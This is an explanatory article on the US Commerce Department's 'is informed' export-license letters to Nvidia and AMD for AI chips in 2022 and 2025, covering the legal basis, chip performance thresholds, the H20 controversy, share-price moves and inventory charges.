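# The US export-license letters to Nvidia and AMD on AI chips

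## How the Commerce Department can require an export license by letter

In August 2022 the US Commerce Department told the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD that they needed a license to export their leading artificial-intelligence chips (Nvidia's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI250) to China. In April 2025 it did the same for Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, weaker chips that the companies had designed to stay within the limits of the rules then in force.

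Both times the notice came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the department that runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), BIS keeps a list of controlled goods and technology, and whether an exporter needs a license for a listed item ordinarily depends on the reason for the control and on the destination.

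A license requirement is less strict than a ban because the exporter can apply for permission. BIS judges the application by a stated standard, the license review policy. Under a "presumption of denial," the applicant should expect a refusal, and some lawyers regard that policy as a ban in practice. Under "case-by-case" review, the outcome is open. The government can therefore make a license requirement nearly as strict as a ban, or much less strict, by changing the review policy and leaving the requirement itself in place. The H20 needed a license from April 2025, and by August BIS had approved it for sale in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

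### From a finding of risk to a binding notice

An exporter can normally work out from published text whether it needs a license. It needs one if the item is on the list for that destination, or if the exporter knows the item is going to a use that the EAR restrict regardless of what the item is. These use-based restrictions are called end-use controls. "Knowledge" in them includes awareness of a high probability of such a use, so a company cannot avoid the requirement by choosing not to find out.

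Two end-use controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's EAR matter for the chip letters. Section 744.21, *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, covers armed forces, national police, intelligence bodies and those who support military production in seven countries, including China. Section 744.23, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, covers, among other things, chips for supercomputers in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which also include China.

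In both sections, paragraph (a) contains a general prohibition that depends on what the exporter knows. Paragraph (b) allows BIS to create a license requirement by informing someone of it, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. This requirement applies regardless of what the exporter knows. A company that believes, even correctly, that its customer is an ordinary cloud provider still needs the license.

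BIS must first find an "unacceptable risk" that an item will be used in, or diverted to, one of the restricted end uses. Neither paragraph defines "unacceptable", sets a standard of proof or requires BIS to show the company its evidence. A finding can also cover more items than the general prohibition. For China, §744.21(a) applies only to items in a particular supplement to the regulations, whereas §744.21(b) applies to "any item".

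BIS can then give notice by writing to one company or by amending the EAR in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. Section 744.21(b) also allows a separate Federal Register notice that leaves the regulations unchanged. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, may give individual notice. It can be oral, but a written notice signed by the Deputy Assistant Secretary or a designee must follow within two working days. Read literally, this allows a phone call to stop a shipment before any document exists. Nvidia's experience in 2022 was about as abrupt. The government informed it on August 26 of a requirement that took effect immediately, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Recent Actions by Commerce Department Reiterates Increased Enforcement of Export Restrictions* (2022), which cites the company's filing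 with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) gives the fullest official account of what an "is informed" letter contains. Each letter states which items or activities need a license, which review policy BIS will apply and how to apply. A recipient that goes ahead without a license violates the EAR and faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as for any other unlicensed export. The guidance also describes milder notices, such as the "red flag" letter, which warns a company that a customer may have passed goods on illegally. A company can respond to a red flag letter by investigating and resolving the concern, but after an "is informed" letter it must apply for a license or give up the sale.

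Neither paragraph (b) addresses goods in transit. The license requirement applies to an "export, reexport, or transfer (in-country)", and the last two terms cover onward shipment from a third country and a change of hands inside one. A chip that has left the United States but has not reached its buyer could therefore still need a license at a later step. Whether it does seems to depend on how BIS words the particular letter.

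BIS fairly clearly relied on §744.21, the military provision, in 2022. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022) and the trade lawyer McPherson's *BIS "Individual" Notice Impose New Export Licensing Requirement on Certain NVIDIA Chips* (2022) both point to it, and the supercomputer control came only with the October 2022 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). For 2025, the wording suggests §744.23(b). The government told Nvidia that the H20 "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). That phrase is nearly the language of §744.23(b).

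Section 744.23(b), however, provides for notice about exports "to a certain end-user", while the 2025 requirement covered shipments to China generally. The 2024 guidance describes the power more broadly, as covering specific items going to "specific entities or destinations". A company that wanted to contest a letter might start with the regulation's narrower wording.

### An old clause with a new use

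The notice clause is much older than the worry about AI chips. It appears in a 2001 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy*, when the agency was still called the Bureau of Export Administration, in the controls on nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons uses. The wording was already close to today's, including the "unacceptable risk" and the two working days. The clause is meant for cases where a pump or a valve, for example, is harmless almost everywhere but dangerous at one particular plant, which the government may know about when the exporter does not.

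In 2003 the agency extended the clause to general-purpose microprocessors for military users. The 2011 edition of that control, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, still tied notice to "specified end-users". The chip letters go much further because they single out a product sold to many customers across a whole country.

The text has changed in small ways. The 2001 and 2011 versions required the Deputy Assistant Secretary to sign the written notice personally, but a designee may now sign it. Lowenstein Sandler listed six countries under §744.21 in September 2022, and Nicaragua has since become the seventh. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that opened a path for some chip sales to China, changed the review standards in §744.23(d) but not the notice power in §744.23(b). Both sections were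 still in force under the same titles in July 2026, according to the index in CustomsMobile's *Control Policy*.

### Letters and published rules

The plainest advantage of a letter is speed. According to *Biden to hit China with broader curbs on U.S. chip and tool*, a September 2022 Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News, letters let the department skip a lengthy rule-writing process but apply only to the companies that receive them. A rule would extend the same restrictions to other American firms with similar technology, including those trying to challenge Nvidia and AMD. The department issued such a rule on October 7, 2022, six weeks after the notice to Nvidia.

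A letter is also far less visible. The public learned of the 2022 requirement because Nvidia, a listed company, disclosed it to investors. At first the trade press could only infer what kind of document Nvidia had received. A headline reprinted in Export Compliance Daily's *Top ECD Articles You May Have Missed From Last Week* (2022) said the new requirements "Suggest" an "is informed" letter. Thea Kendler, a senior BIS official, confirmed the letters later in September. BIS gave broad reasons for them. According to McPherson, it said that the notices came out of a review of existing policy on China and that it might use a range of legal, regulatory and enforcement tools to keep advanced technology out of the wrong hands. These reasons explain the direction of policy, but not why BIS judged the risk from these particular chips unacceptable in August 2022 rather than six months earlier.

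Other companies may have received letters that never became public. Mayer Brown (2022) cites a New York Times report, based on one anonymous source, that companies making tools or design software had received similar letters in the same weeks. A private company with no duty to inform investors could comply without disclosing the letter.

A company has no more right to comment in advance on a BIS rule than on a BIS letter. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires US agencies to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and delay the rule's effect, but the U.S. Code exempts most functions under the Export Control Reform Act from those requirements. BIS used the exemption for its January 2026 rule, which took effect on the day it was published, without a prior proposal.

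BIS often invites comments on a rule it has already issued. For its October 2023 revision of the chip controls, the docket of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) lists 41 comments, with a deadline in January 2024, two months after the revision took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) contains the agency's replies to comments on the equipment part of the October 2022 rule, which came a year later, a long delay for any company that had lost a sale. An individual letter involves no such public exchange or published reasons.

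The statute also requires the President to notify two congressional committees in advance of proposed changes to the EAR and to explain them, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Title 50, §4821*. A letter to one company does not change the regulations, so on a plain reading it does not trigger that requirement.

### The dispute over regulating by letter

Trade lawyers most often complain that the letters treat companies unequally. Nancy Fischer of the law firm Pillsbury told a defense industry conference in 2023 that a company that gets a letter may lose the Chinese market for a product while a competitor that got none keeps selling there, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says*. Because the items are not on the control list, the rest of the industry has no published guide to which products need a license. Fischer wanted expert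 groups from companies and government to work out the right scope of the rules. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip makers' trade body, had also objected, because the 2022 letters forced some firms to stop sales before BIS announced the general rule.

The main argument for letters is that they can take effect immediately, before buyers have time to stockpile. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2025 report, BIS needs time to develop controls, and the process can signal to firms what is coming, so Chinese companies may stockpile chips and equipment in the meantime. A letter can also be limited to specific companies. If only two companies sell the chips that worry the government, a rule for the whole industry makes many other firms do compliance work for little extra security.

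This defense seems strong for August 2022. BIS wrote to both Nvidia and AMD, which limited the unfairness between the two best-known suppliers, and it issued a general rule within weeks. The defense is weaker for April 2025, because the government told Nvidia that the H20 requirement would last "for the indefinite future", and a need for speed cannot justify leaving a restriction in a private letter indefinitely.

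It is hard to say how common these letters have become. Lowenstein Sandler wrote in 2022 that BIS rarely used them, and a year later Fischer was seeing "more and more" of them, but both are practitioners' impressions without a count. BIS has also used the letters for products other than AI chips. In 2025 it told makers of chip-design software that they needed licenses for China, then withdrew the requirement in July after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets.

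A recipient has some recourse, but the terms favor the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* allows a person "directly and adversely affected" by an administrative action to appeal to the department's Under Secretary for Industry and Security within 45 days of the date on the written notice. The Under Secretary may grant or refuse an informal hearing and must decide within a "reasonable time," and that decision is final. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it. The provisions do not mention "is informed" letters, either as open to appeal or among the excluded actions, which include the issuing of a regulation. A company under a letter therefore appears to have a formal appeal that a company under a rule lacks.

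Companies have less recourse in court because the exemption in the U.S. Code also covers the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on judicial review, the usual basis for suing an agency. A company can still argue that BIS exceeded its legal authority. FedEx made that argument in a suit over its liability for customers' illegal exports, but a federal appeals court upheld the suit's dismissal in July 2022. A chip maker would also have to consider that it needs licenses from the agency it would be suing.

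### What the official record leaves out

It is unclear whether anyone has published the full text of a letter to Nvidia or AMD. The 2024 guidance includes sample wording for a "red flag" letter but not for an "is informed" letter. In *BIS Issues Guidance on Addressing Export Diversion Risks* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for that guidance, the enforcement official Matthew Axelrod presented all these notices as ways to share information that helps exporters screen their customers. That description fits a warning about a suspect trading firm in a third country, but it hardly covers an order to Nvidia about its own chips.

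The regulations gave BIS the power to send the letters and specified their form, but they do not reveal what intelligence supported the finding of risk or whether the stated risk was the only motive. The official explanations for the H20 control differ. In April 2025 the government cited the danger of a Chinese supercomputer. Three months later, when it said it would let the sales resume, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the control as a bargaining tool in that spring's trade talks with Beijing. Both explanations may be true, since a government can trade away a restriction it first imposed for security reasons, but the public statements do not show how much each mattered in April.

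## What the letters to Nvidia and AMD required

The letters are apparently unpublished, so the best evidence of their terms is what Nvidia and AMD told investors. Between quarterly reports, listed American companies disclose important events by filing Form 8-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### The notices of August 2022

Nvidia disclosed its new license requirement on August 31, 2022, five days after the government informed the company of it. The requirement took effect immediately and applied to any future export of the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China, including Hong Kong, and to Russia, according to the filing quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*.

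Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* gives a longer extract. The requirement also covered the A100X, a card that combines an A100 with a networking processor, and any system containing the chips, such as Nvidia's DGX computers. Nvidia also needed a license to export technology for supporting or developing the covered products.

The clause on future chips mattered most in the long run. It covered any later Nvidia chip that roughly equaled or beat the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips. An equally powerful chip with slower links therefore fell outside the requirement, and Nvidia soon built one.

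The government told Nvidia that the license requirement addressed the risk of the chips being put to military use, or diverted to military users, in China and Russia. In practice, it affected sales to China, because Nvidia stopped direct sales to Russia during the same financial year.

The government began to make allowances within a day of the disclosure, although some coverage, including *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (McGregor, 2022), called the measure a ban. On September 1 Nvidia announced that it could make the exports and transfers needed to finish developing the H100. It could also make the exports needed to support American customers of the A100 until March 1, 2023, and handle orders for both chips through its Hong Kong facility until September 1, 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022). The allowances kept Nvidia's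 own development and logistics running but did not permit it to sell the chips to Chinese customers. The August notice had disrupted this work, although the work had little to do with the military risk behind the notice.

An AMD spokesman said that US officials had told the company to stop exporting its top AI chip, the MI250, to China, but that it believed the older MI100 was unaffected and expected no material impact on its business (Reuters, 2022). In its next quarterly report, AMD said the requirement also covered the MI250X and exports to Russia, and named BIS as the source, whereas Nvidia had referred only to the "U.S. government".

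AMD's published specifications suggest why it thought the license requirement would not affect the MI100. At 16 bits, the MI250 performs about 362 trillion operations per second and the MI100 about 185 trillion, compared with 312 trillion for Nvidia's A100. If BIS gave AMD a threshold close to Nvidia's, the MI250 was above it and the MI100 was far below.

### A rule for every exporter

The chip rule of October 7, 2022 set numerical limits for much the same test. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, gave them as 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits together with an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Multiplying 300 by 16 gives a limit of 4,800 in the measure BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP). The A100 has a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and an interconnect bandwidth of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so BIS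 seems to have set the limits just low enough to include it.

The rule added two entries to the control list, 3A090 for such chips and 4A090 for computers containing them. From October 21, any exporter needed a license to send them to China, and so did foreign manufacturers that relied on certain American technology. BIS would review most applications under a presumption of denial.

The official reasons also broadened. In August the government had cited military use and military users to Nvidia. In October the Bureau of Industry and Security added surveillance and human rights abuses, and specified military uses such as designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Kendler also repeated the National Security Advisor's view that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, a view under which even a sale to a wholly civilian Chinese company is a concern.

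Computer makers that build machines around Nvidia's and AMD's chips had received no letters, according to a question submitted for Kendler's briefing. She confirmed that October 21 was the last day such companies could ship the newly controlled computers to China without a license. For eight weeks, Nvidia apparently needed a license to send a DGX to a Chinese customer, while a computer maker that already had the same chips in stock could send machines built with them without one. Kendler would not comment on whether BIS had issued specific letters.

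### The A800 and H800, and the rule of October 2023

Nvidia responded to the two-part test by making versions of its chips that met only one part. The A800 kept the A100's processing power, but Nvidia cut the interconnect bandwidth from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was an H100 with its interconnect bandwidth cut from 900 to 400. Nvidia could sell both in China without a license. The lower bandwidth slowed the chips somewhat when thousands of them had to work together on one model, but each chip did AI calculations as fast as the original.

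BIS closed this route in October 2023 by dropping interconnect bandwidth from the test. In its place it put performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. A limit on TPP alone would have left buyers free to assemble the same power from many small, efficient chips. Taken together, the tiers of the 2023 rule cover a data-center chip that meets any of these conditions:

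- a TPP of at least 4,800;
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6;
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2023) lists the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and the RTX 4090 gaming chip among the affected products. The license requirement now extended beyond China to countries including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It also applied to any customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a Country Group D:5 country, such as China, so a Chinese company could not avoid it by buying through a subsidiary abroad.

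Nvidia also received at least two individual notices in 2023. Between May and July, the government imposed an additional requirement on some A100 and H100 products going to "certain customers and other regions, including some countries in the Middle East", according to the filing quoted in Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia’s sales of AI chips*. Nvidia did not name the customers or the countries.

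The other notice brought the October rule forward. Nvidia had expected 30 days before the rule took effect, but on October 23 the government told it that the controls applied immediately to data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). Nvidia had been trying to deliver some 2024 orders before the original mid-November effective date, Fortune (2023) reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Those planned deliveries would be an obvious reason to bring the date forward, though the government may have had others.

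### How the H20 passed the published limits

The H20, which Nvidia launched in 2024, was its main answer to the 2023 rule. The chip performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, according to Nvidia's datasheet, so its TPP is:

148 × 16 = 2,368

Its silicon measures about 814 square millimeters, the same as the H100's, which gives a performance density of:

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20's TPP of 2,368 is below 4,800. It is also about one percent below 2,400, the level at which the density limit of 1.6 starts to apply. A chip with a TPP above 1,600 is still controlled if its density is 3.2 or more, but the H20's density is 2.9, so it passes.

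The chip's large area helped keep it under the density limit. A chip smaller than 740 square millimeters with the same processing power would have exceeded that limit. Nvidia in effect took a chip the size of the H100 and disabled most of its computing capacity.

It did not cut the chip's memory or its links. The table's figures are for the server versions of the chips. They are calculated from Nvidia's specifications and exclude the higher speeds that Nvidia advertises for calculations that can skip zeros.

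| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's processing power, the same interconnect bandwidth and 19% more memory bandwidth. The 2023 limits did not cover either kind of bandwidth.

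### The notices of April 2025

BIS based its next notice on bandwidth. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 and any other chip achieving the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", according to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025). On April 14 the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia told investors the next day. The government said the requirement addressed the risk that the chips would be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China.

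The letters required a license for exports to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and the other D:5 countries, and to companies anywhere that had their headquarters or ultimate parent in those countries. This was wider than the 2022 notice, which Nvidia had described only in terms of exports to China and Russia. The 2023 rule had introduced the test based on a buyer's headquarters.

AMD filed its *Form 8-K* (2025) a day after Nvidia. AMD's filing describes almost the same destinations and states that the requirement applied to the MI308. AMD wrote that it had completed its "initial assessment" on April 15, but did not say when it had learned of the requirement or what risk the government had in mind. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the Commerce Department had confirmed that the restriction covered the H20, the MI308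 and their equivalents.

Export lawyers and analysts commonly call the April notices "is informed" letters, though neither company used that term. The label seems right, because BIS imposed the requirement on named companies without publishing a rule.

### Was the H20 a security risk?

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favors tighter chip controls, argued in April 2025 that the H20 was dangerous despite its low processing power. Part of its case concerned inference, which means running an AI model after it has been trained. A language model produces text piece by piece, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. An H20 can read up to 4,000 gigabytes a second. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, it can read them at most 57 times a second, compared with about 48 times for an H100. For a single user, the H20 could therefore produce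 text faster than the H100, which BIS had banned from ordinary sale to China two years earlier.

The advantage shrinks or disappears when a chip serves many users at once, because it then does more calculation each time it reads the parameters. In training, where calculation usually matters most, a buyer would need six to seven H20s to match the processing power of one H100.

The think tank's other argument was about supercomputers, also the government's stated concern. Fast links make it practical to join many weak chips into one powerful machine. The think tank alleged that the Chinese internet company Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, very likely in breach of the existing supercomputer control. It made a similar allegation about the machine that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used to train its V3 model.

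Such a breach is easier than it may sound because the EAR defines "supercomputer" broadly. A system qualifies if it can perform 100 quadrillion operations per second at 64 bits, or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits, within about 1,200 cubic meters, roughly the volume of one data hall. The H20 is slow at 64 bits, so a buyer would need about 100,000 of them to reach that threshold, but only 2,700 to 4,500 to reach the 32-bit threshold, depending on which of the datasheet's two 32-bit figures is used. A large internet company could reach the lower number in the ordinary course of business, with no military connection.

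This makes the government's stated risk credible, but it raises the question of why a new requirement was necessary, since the existing control already covered a seller that knew of such a machine. The letter applied regardless of what the seller knew. That is useful if Chinese buyers conceal how they arrange their chips, but much less useful if BIS could have enforced the existing control by investigating a few very large customers.

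Nvidia publicly answered only part of this case. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNN in July 2025 that China's military would not build on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. His argument is reasonable for weapons systems that must last for decades, but weaker for a research group that needs computing time this year. It also does not cover civilian supercomputers, which the EAR restrict too.

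In its quarterly report of May 2025, Nvidia also warned that license requirements encourage Chinese customers to seek alternatives and may increase investment in foreign competitors, whose chips US controls are less likely to reach. Nvidia had a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument could still be correct. That depends on how quickly Chinese firms can make comparable chips in large numbers. If they can do so soon, Nvidia loses a market and China loses little computing power, but otherwise China goes without the computing power of each H20 that Nvidia cannot sell.

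The think tank's technical claims about the H20 seem sound. The strongest argument for restricting the chip seems to be its inference performance, which rivaled the H100's. But the government told Nvidia the reason was the risk of the chip being used in supercomputers, perhaps because the regulations contain an end-use control for supercomputers and none for inference.

### Why the filings are incomplete

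Both companies made their 2025 disclosures under "Other Events", the Securities and Exchange Commission's heading for news that a company may choose to report because it thinks investors would find it important. A company that expects a letter to have little effect on its business may therefore say very little about it. AMD expected no material impact in 2022, and its next quarterly report covered the MI250 requirement in one sentence among its risk factors.

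The companies also paraphrased the letters. Nvidia described the 2025 threshold as the bandwidth of the H20, which is about 4,000 gigabytes per second for memory. The Financial Times reported the same month that Intel had told Chinese customers a chip would need a license if it had at least 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 1,100 of input-output bandwidth, or 1,700 of the two combined. If BIS gave Nvidia the same figures, its license requirement covered chips with much lower bandwidth than an investor would have guessed from the filing.

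Later filings are less exact about the history. In a May 2025 report, Nvidia described the August 2022 letter and the October 2022 rule as a single set of restrictions that the government "announced" that quarter, although the government had announced only the rule. The same report listed the B200, which Nvidia did not unveil until 2024, among the products covered by the October 2023 requirements.

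According to BIS's guidance, every "is informed" letter specifies a license review policy, but neither company mentioned one in its April 2025 filing. AMD told investors that it expected to apply for licenses and that there was "no assurance" of getting them. Investors could not tell from this whether BIS had told AMD to expect a refusal or had left the outcome open.

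## Share prices and write-downs after the letters

Investors learned of both license requirements after the New York market closed. The change in share prices roughly reflects how much they expected the letters to cost the companies, whose accounts record part of the actual cost.

### How the shares moved

The 2022 after-hours figures below come from RTTNews' *NVIDIA : U.S. Imposes New License Requirement* (2022) and McGregor. The 2022 closing figures come from Fierce Electronics' *Export rule clobbers Nvidia, AMD stock in US-China tension* and the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 9/1/2022* (2022). Nellis and Freifeld, and Lim in *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban* (2025), reported slightly different after-hours falls for 2025. The 2025 closing figures come from the Associated Press' *U.S. stocks drop as Nvidia slides* (2025) and Briefing.com's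 *Stock Market Update* (2025). The chip index is the Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks 30 companies.

| | August 31 – September 1, 2022 | April 15–16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, after hours | −6.6% | −6% to −7% |
| AMD, after hours | −3.7% | −7% to −7.6% |
| Nvidia, next close | −7.7% | −6.9% |
| AMD, next close | −3% | −7.3% |
| Chip index, next close | nearly −2% | −4.1% |
| S&P 500, next close | +0.3% | −2.2% |

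A price move over such a short window measures how far news changed investors' expectations of future profit. It leaves out whatever they had already expected, and it includes everything else they learned in the same hours. Economists therefore subtract the return that the share would probably have had anyway, and call the remainder the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

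Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its usual return on a day when the market is flat. Suppose that α is zero and that Nvidia usually moved twice as far as the S&P 500, so that β is 2. Its abnormal return was then −7.7 − (2 × 0.3) = −8.3% on September 1, 2022, and −6.9 − (2 × −2.2) = −2.5% on April 16, 2025. With a β of 1, the figures are −8.0% and −4.7%. The choice of β affects the 2025 figure much more because the market moved much further that day.

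The trade war makes it hard to separate the letter's effect on Nvidia's share price in 2025. Companies around the world were warning that President Trump's tariffs had made their forecasts less certain, and selling grew on the afternoon of April 16 after Jerome Powell, the head of the Federal Reserve, spoke about the tariffs' effect on the economy. Nvidia's news was also one reason the market fell, so subtracting the market's move removes some of the letter's effect. The after-hours prices from the evening before were not affected by Powell's speech, but they are less reliable because fewer people trade then. Nvidia closed on April 16 at about its price of the previous evening, even though the market had fallen in the meantime, so the evening traders may have overreacted.

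AMD's shares fell that evening, before the company had published anything, because the Commerce Department had named the MI308 in a statement. AMD published an estimate of its charge the next day, which seems to have moved the price very little.

Nvidia's closing price on September 1, 2022 reflects both the bad news and some relief, because the company announced the government's temporary allowances that day. The shares fell as much as 12% during the day, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Tumbles After New US Rule Threatens Chip Exports to China* (2022). At midday, the company had lost about $40 billion in market value, according to The Business Standard's *Nvidia sinks sector after US restricts China sales*. By the close, the loss was about $29 billion. The allowances may explain some of that recovery, but the whole market also rose late in the session.

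Even $29 billion is about 70 times the $400 million of quarterly sales that Nvidia had told investors might be affected. A gap that large is plausible because a share price reflects profits for many years ahead. The $400 million was about 6.7% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, so a 7.7% fall is about what one would expect if investors thought those sales were permanently lost. They may instead have expected a smaller loss and feared further controls. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo said at the time that investors worried that the government would extend the restrictions to more chips, which would also explain why AMD's shares fell even though the company expected no material effect.

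The 2025 fall in Nvidia's share price looks small given that customers billed in China had brought in 13% of its revenue, according to Lim. Investors may have seen the restriction coming, or expected Nvidia to sell more elsewhere. They may also have doubted that the restriction would last. Marc Einstein of the research firm Counterpoint told Lim that any trade deal with China would probably cover the chip controls.

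No academic event study of either disclosure seems to exist. Economists have used event studies to examine related events, such as BIS's restrictions on particular Chinese customers, and found that shares of those customers' American suppliers tended to fall afterward. Such studies pool many companies and dates so that unrelated news averages out, and two companies and two dates are too few for that.

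### Three measures of loss

Press coverage of the letters often confused three amounts. Sales at risk are forecast sales that a company might no longer make. A write-down is an accounting charge for inventory, or commitments to buy inventory, that is no longer worth what the company paid or agreed to pay. Lost revenue is what customers would have paid if the government had not intervened, which nobody can observe directly.

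Suppose a chip costs $3,000 to make and sells for $10,000. If the government blocks the sale and no one else wants the chip, the company writes down $3,000 and loses $10,000 in revenue. Adding the two would overstate the harm, because the company is $10,000 worse off in total, with a $3,000 loss instead of a $7,000 profit. If the customer buys another of the company's chips for $8,000 instead, the lost revenue is only $2,000.

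### The $400 million of 2022

Nvidia's forecast for the quarter, issued on August 24, two days before the government's notice, included about $400 million in "potential sales to China" that the license requirement might affect. Nvidia could lose those sales only if customers refused its alternative products, or if the government denied licenses or took too long over them. It was already offering Chinese customers chips that needed no license. Tom's Hardware named the A30, a slower relative of the A100, as one possibility.

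In its November 2022 results filing, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $5.93 billion and said that sales of alternative products in China had "largely offset" the decline caused by the restrictions. It gave no figure for the remainder. If "largely" means more than half, the net reduction in revenue was under $200 million, or at most about 3% of the quarter's revenue, even if the restrictions blocked the full $400 million.

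The same filing reports a larger figure, an inventory charge of $702 million, about half of it for chips Nvidia had committed to buy. Nvidia attributed the charge largely to weaker data-center demand in China and did not mention the letter as a cause. Its inventory charges had been even higher in the previous quarter, which ended before the notice arrived, so it already had too much stock. But lost sales to Chinese customers who could no longer buy the A100 would also appear in the accounts as weaker demand, and the filing does not separate the two causes.

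### From $5.5 billion to $4.5 billion

In April 2025 Nvidia warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. For the quarter that ended twelve days later, on April 27, it recorded a charge of $4.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). Colette Kress, the company's chief financial officer, said on the results call that the charge was smaller because Nvidia had been able to reuse certain materials. She did not list them, though memory and other parts that several products share seem the most likely.

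The charge cut Nvidia's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of producing what it sold, from 71.3% to 61.0%. The company still made a net profit of $18.8 billion on revenue of $44.1 billion.

Before the requirement took effect, Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. It said it was then unable to ship another $2.5 billion of them before the quarter ended. In its forecast for the following quarter, Nvidia assumed a further loss of about $8.0 billion in H20 revenue, bringing the total to $10.5 billion in less than four months. Huang put the figure at $15 billion in a May interview with the newsletter Stratechery but did not say what period it covered.

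These are all the company's own estimates, and Nvidia had an interest in showing Washington that the control was expensive. They also don't account for other uses of the freed factory capacity. If Nvidia could sell every chip its suppliers could make, some of the capacity meant for the H20 could go to other products, and the true loss was smaller. In the quarter to July, Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers and still took in $46.7 billion, more than the $45 billion it had forecast, according to *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025). That is weak evidence either way, since demand for its other chips was growing fast anyway.

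Huang's often-repeated figure of $50 billion was his estimate of what China could be worth to Nvidia in a year if the company could offer competitive products there. The H20 was arguably not competitive. Kress thought H20 sales could reach $5 billion at best in the quarter after July.

### Why the H20 was hard to sell elsewhere

*Collateral Damage*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, observes that a company that cannot get a license has to find other buyers. This was fairly easy in 2022 because the A100 sold in China was the same product sold in the United States, where cloud companies were buying it by the tens of thousands.

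Nvidia had designed the H20 primarily for China. Customers who could buy the H100 had little reason to want the weaker chip, except perhaps for inference. Chip companies order from their manufacturers many months ahead, so Nvidia was also committed to paying for H20s it had not yet received.

In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China. A company that sells goods it has already written down can reverse, or "release", part of the earlier charge, which raises its reported profit. Nvidia released $180 million this way, about 4% of the original charge.

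### AMD's MI308

AMD forecast a charge of up to $800 million for the MI308 and recorded about that amount in the quarter to June 2025. The charge pushed it to an operating loss of $134 million, on revenue of $7.7 billion. It also expected the license requirement to reduce its revenue for the year by about $1.5 billion.

AMD later recovered far more of its charge than Nvidia had by July. In the last quarter of 2025, when it sold some MI308s to China under license, AMD released about $360 million, or 45%, of its $800 million charge. That left a net cost of roughly $440 million. The original charge therefore overstates the letter's effect on AMD's inventory, though neither figure includes lost sales.

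### The two episodes in proportion

Nvidia's quarterly revenue was more than seven times as large in early 2025 as in late 2022, so the dollar amounts are a poor measure of each letter's financial effect. The table compares each amount with the company's revenue for the same quarter.

| Company and quarter | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, to October 2022 | $400 million of sales at risk | 6.7% |
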